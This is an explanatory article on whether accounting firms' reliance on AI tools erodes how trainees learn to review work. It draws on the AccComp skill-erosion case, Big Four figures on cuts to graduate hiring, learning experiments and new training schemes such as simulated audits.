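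KPMG sees "clear time-saving opportunities" in AI audits but declined to say whether its fees would fall. KPMG International has already persuaded its own auditor to charge less by arguing that AI makes the work cheaper.

Counting only hours can mislead a firm about whether a tool saves money, because the people who save time are often not the ones who spend extra time on review. Suppose a tool saves six hours of work by a trainee whose time costs the firm £40 an hour, a saving of £240. The partner trusts the draft less than she would the trainee's own work, so she spends an extra hour and a half reviewing it at £200 an hour, which costs £300. The firm loses £60 overall, even though its staff work four and a half fewer hours.

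## How accountants gain and keep the skill to review

A partner reviewing an AI tool's draft has to know what a good draft looks like. Most partners learned this as trainees, by preparing drafts that a senior colleague corrected. AI tools now do much of that preparation, so firms have to decide how future reviewers will learn.

### What reviewing skill is

Reviewing skill is the ability to find what is wrong or missing in work prepared by another person or a tool, judge whether it matters and decide what to do about it. It includes leaving correct work alone, because querying every entry costs more than the errors it uncovers.

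Erik Nakamura, Daily Journal's finance chief, told The Daily Upside that when he reviews AI-assisted work, he wants to know whether the analysis agrees with the underlying data, whether the accounting treatment is appropriate, and whether an apparent exception is a real problem or a result of missing information. The last question is often the hardest because the answer may not be in the file.

A professional qualification is some evidence of this skill, but exam questions usually contain hints about which rule to apply. A reviewer has to notice a refund clause on page 9 of a contract without any hint. Nakamura therefore looks for "demonstrated judgment" as well as a credential. Years of service are also an imperfect guide, because people lose skills they stop using.

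Using an AI tool and reviewing its output take different skills. Someone can get a tool to produce a fluent summary of a lease without knowing whether the company has recorded the lease correctly. PwC UK doesn't ask graduate applicants to use an AI assistant in its hiring tests. "We can teach people to prompt," its chief people officer, Phillippa O'Connor, explains in The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026).

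### A margin that doesn't fit the business

Suppose an AI tool prepares the joinery company's annual accounts. The debits equal the credits and the bank account reconciles.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | £800,000 | £840,000 |
| Timber and workshop wages | £520,000 | £462,000 |
| Gross profit | £280,000 | £378,000 |
| Gross margin | 35% | 45% |
| Timber and furniture in stock at year end | £40,000 | £95,000 |
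| Loan interest | £6,000 | £0 |

The gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct costs of making the furniture. An experienced reviewer would pause at this figure. She knows that timber went up in price, the joiners had a pay rise in April and the company didn't raise its prices, so the margin should have fallen. Instead, it rose. At last year's margin, timber and wages would have cost £546,000, which is £84,000 more than the books show.

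She then looks for something that could explain the gap. A high stock figure reduces the year's costs, because the company carries the cost of unsold timber and furniture into the next year. She has seen the timber store and doubts that it could hold as much wood as the figure implies. If the company really has about £40,000 of stock, as it did last year, the figure is £55,000 too high, which would explain about two-thirds of the gap. Missing timber bills from December might explain the rest.

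She also notices the interest line. The company still owes the bank money, so the tool may have recorded the interest as loan repayment.

Software can calculate the margin and flag the change, and a language model could suggest the same explanations. But the reviewer knows the business, so she can tell which explanation to test first. She could still be wrong. The 45% margin might be correct if the company had switched from cheap tables to fitted kitchens, so she would ask for the stock count before changing anything.

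### The training argument

Many accountants worry that AI will leave the profession short of people who can do this. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accountants learned to review by preparing work and having it corrected.
2. AI tools now do much of that preparation.
3. Nothing else teaches the same skill.
4. Future reviewers will therefore be weaker.

Trainees learn much more from preparing some kinds of work than others. Working out the Northgate prepayment teaches a trainee to look for contract dates, but a week of copying invoice numbers into a spreadsheet teaches little after the first morning. In ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026), Allee Bonnard, who runs Deloitte's UK audit business, gives preparing and sending confirmation letters as an example of the manual work that AI is changing. Auditors use these letters to ask outsiders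 such as banks to confirm a balance, and a trainee can understand why they matter without sending hundreds of them.

The traditional route didn't produce perfect reviewers either. The experienced managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment missed many of the errors.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

The most detailed evidence from accounting comes from a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls it AccComp to protect its identity. AccComp kept the books of other companies, including their fixed assets, which are things a business uses for years, such as saws and buildings.

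Fixed assets are awkward because the accounts and the tax return may spread their cost differently. Suppose the accounts charge £3,000 of a £12,000 saw against the first year's profit, while the tax rules allow £6,000. Somebody has to track the £3,000 difference until later years reverse it. An energy company may have many such assets.

In 2008 AccComp bought software that calculated the depreciation, tracked the differences and produced reports laid out like the official tax form. It made very few mistakes, and the accountants gradually stopped checking it. When the tax agency asked a question, one of them copied the software's suggested reply. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but outside training was optional and nobody tested what the others knew.

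In 2015 managers replaced the software to simplify the firm's systems. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the employee responsible for the training soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the accountants hadn't realised that the old software had recorded them. AccComp had to call in the software company's consultants to trace the differences.

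The loss affected experienced staff as well as newer ones. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years and had handled fixed assets before the software arrived, was no longer sure how to do the task. Two colleagues who joined the department around the time the firm introduced the software never gained knowledge as deep as hers. This gives some support to the premise that accountants learn by preparing work, though the evidence comes from very few people.

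The accountants recovered their skills by studying old files, the tax rules and the software's manual, and by rebuilding the software's calculations in spreadsheets. The firm ran workshops, required outside training and had staff write their own instructions. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

### What the case shows about current AI

The software at AccComp followed rules to do one narrow task, and did it reliably. The trouble began when the firm removed it. The case is therefore good evidence that accountants can forget how to do work they have handed over to software. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would catch a language model's errors, because the old software made so few mistakes.

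Current AI could make the problem better or worse. A tool that makes visible mistakes every week may keep its users alert. But AI can also take over many tasks at once, so an accountant might lose several skills, while AccComp's staff lost one.

The evidence from AccComp is limited. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. Most of the account depends on what people remembered, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills. The earlier *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same case, so it isn't independent confirmation. Two experts interviewed by Athow (2025) apply lessons from the case to today's AI, but they offer opinions and no new data.

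Sue defended her reliance on the software by pointing out that it worked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) accepts that losing a routine skill matters little if the tool is always right and always available, but argues that this reasoning fails where the tool is weakest and where people have to work without it. An accountant who signs a tax return also remains responsible for it, whether or not she could have prepared it.

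### What has happened to junior hiring

If firms use tools for preparation, they may also hire fewer trainees. The best-known hiring figures come from an internal PwC presentation that Business Insider reported in August 2025. Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring* gives the totals, and SightsIn Plus (2025) adds the figures for audit. HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring* gives the UK figures for the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms.

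| Entry-level recruits | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC US, tax and assurance | 3,242 in the year to June 2025 | 2,197 projected for fiscal 2028 | 32% fewer |
| PwC US, audit only | 1,676 in the year to June 2025 | 1,015 projected for fiscal 2028 | 39% fewer |
| KPMG UK | 1,399 | 942 | 33% fewer |
| Deloitte UK | 1,700 | 1,400 | 18% fewer |
| EY UK | Not given | 1,600 | 11% fewer |
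| PwC UK | Not given | 1,500 | 6% fewer |

(HRreview gives KPMG's cut as 29%, which doesn't match its own numbers.)

PwC confirmed that it was reducing its US campus hiring but didn't confirm the figures on the slides. The reported causes were technology, moving work to cheaper countries and unusually few people leaving. In August 2026 PwC's US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said the firm had hired fewer consultants and accountants but more data scientists that year than two years earlier, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*. This fits the projection but doesn't show that the firm is on course for a one-third cut.

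Each cause affects training differently. When work moves abroad, somebody there still learns to review, although that person may never become a manager in the United States. When fewer people leave, a firm can hire fewer trainees and still end up with as many reviewers. Suppose a firm needs 60 experienced accountants in five years. It must hire 120 trainees if half of them leave, but only 80, a third fewer, if a quarter leave.

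The latest British figures are steadier. In October 2026 PwC UK confirmed that it had taken on about 1,300 entry-level recruits, roughly the same as the year before (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). Its chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blamed the flat hiring on economic instability and low investment, and expected it to "push back up". In September 2025 he had named weak productivity as the biggest reason for a smaller intake (Fortune, 2025). Amitrano dismissed the idea that AI is reducing the number of young recruits. That is hard to reconcile with his US colleagues' slides, but the British and American offices may well have different reasons.

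PwC UK's figures also depend on what the firm counts. The interview with O'Connor includes a figure of 2,000 entry-level places for the 2026 intake, far more than 1,300, so it probably covers other kinds of place. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) is even less helpful on entry-level hiring, because its analysis of job adverts left out trainees and interns. It found that almost 7% of the firms' adverts in 2025 required AI skills and just under 3% were for audit jobs.

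These figures don't measure what trainees learn. A smaller group might get more of a manager's time, while a group of the usual size might spend three years approving a tool's output. O'Connor says a graduate trainee at PwC UK already does what a senior associate did three to five years ago. This supports the premise that AI is taking over the simpler preparation, and means trainees need judgement sooner.

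### Experiments on learning with AI

Researchers have tested whether people learn less when AI helps them, but so far not in accounting. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who used AI while learning a new set of programming tools scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and the AI didn't save them a significant amount of time. In another, by Barcaui, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

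How people use AI seems to affect whether they keep their skills. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI improved people's work at first but lowered their scores once it was taken away. The average person who had used AI then scored higher than only about a third of the comparison group. The harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for solutions rather than hints. Participants chose what to ask for, so some of the difference may reflect existing differences between them.

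Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse after the help ended. Their earlier scores with AI also made them look more capable than they later were without it. A firm that judges a trainee by her AI-assisted drafts could overestimate her skill in the same way.

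The result closest to accounting review comes from medicine, where doctors checking the bowel for growths are also looking for something that is often absent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* recounts that after doctors began using AI to help find these growths, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

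Other experiments found no lasting harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one in which AI helped people while they used it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards, and warns that the recent results don't establish durable skill loss. Those results make the training argument more plausible but don't settle it for accountants, who learn over years and usually have a supervisor.

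### Simulated audits and returns

Accountants may be able to learn to review through simulated work as well as on the job. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University in New York, expects mock audits and tax returns to become a larger part of training, much as pilots practise on flight simulators. He wants universities and firms to design the exercises together so that students can start before their first job.

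Deloitte is changing how it trains audit graduates in England and Wales. From September 2026, they take 12 of their 14 professional exams in the first year and practise on simulated audits alongside a work placement. They prepare a cash reconciliation by hand and also review one that an AI tool has produced. In the second year, they work on real audits from start to finish. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that all four firms have overhauled their programmes or are doing so.

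A simulation can include errors that a trainee might otherwise see once in five years, and the teacher can immediately show the trainee what they missed. But a simulation can't easily reproduce a director who gives a confident but misleading answer. Trainees expect a training exercise to contain errors, so they may search harder than they would in a real file. Deloitte plans to monitor the first year, but there are no results yet on whether its graduates become better reviewers.

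### Juniors reviewing AI output

Castonguay's students expect to review AI's work early in their careers. A junior who does this could see more leases in a month than her manager saw in a year. But she may approve them without learning anything, especially since junior accountants are more likely to accept suggestions that the software marks as doubtful.

Junior accountants need supervision because they can't learn from errors that nobody points out. Suppose a junior reviews 100 entries, six of which are wrong, and finds four of the errors. She seems to have done well if the firm only counts her corrections, but if a senior colleague checks the same entries and shows her the two errors she missed, she learns what to look for next time. This second check takes senior staff time that the firm hoped to save.

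No published study shows whether accountants who start this way become as good as those who started by preparing work. According to MIT Sloan, Choi and Xie's research leaves open how to prepare for a generation that has never worked without AI.

### Learning from the tool's explanations

Accountants can also learn from an AI tool. They can ask it why a motor counts as an improvement, then ask as many follow-up questions as they like, at any hour. But they have to want the explanation. AccComp's accountants rarely used a function that showed how their software had processed each asset, and their team leader admitted afterwards that they should have used it more.

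That software at least showed the rules it had followed. A language model's explanation is less reliable, and a trainee may learn a false rule from one that sounds convincing. The findings on hints suggest a safer approach: the trainee proposes the entry first, the tool prompts her about anything she has overlooked, and she checks the rule in the accounting standard. This approach has not yet been tested on accountants either.

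### Keeping some work free of AI

PwC UK has chosen not to automate or send abroad some routine work, so that junior staff learn to spot where accounts are less clear-cut than they look. O'Connor says the firm considered a plan with far fewer juniors, then asked how it would train the managers it would need in three to five years. The firm hasn't published evidence that the work it kept teaches juniors what they need to learn.

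A smaller firm could have each trainee prepare one client's month by hand every quarter, then compare her entries with the tool's. Coding 200 transactions at two minutes each takes just under seven hours. She could then investigate the differences, some of which would be the tool's errors. AccComp's recovery suggests that manual work can rebuild a lost skill, although the firm combined it with courses and workshops, so it is unclear which helped most.

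Work without AI also tests a person's own skill. Castonguay recommends giving candidates case studies to solve without AI at interview, then repeating the exercise on the job. For reviewers, the case should be a finished set of accounts with errors to find, because preparing accounts and reviewing them are different skills.

The same exercise could test the training argument. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes a way to measure whether checking work with AI leaves people better or worse at checking alone. An accounting version might randomly assign trainees to review with a tool or by hand for six months, then have everyone review the same unfamiliar accounts without AI. A firm with ten trainees would have too small a sample to learn much, but a professional body could run the test with several hundred.
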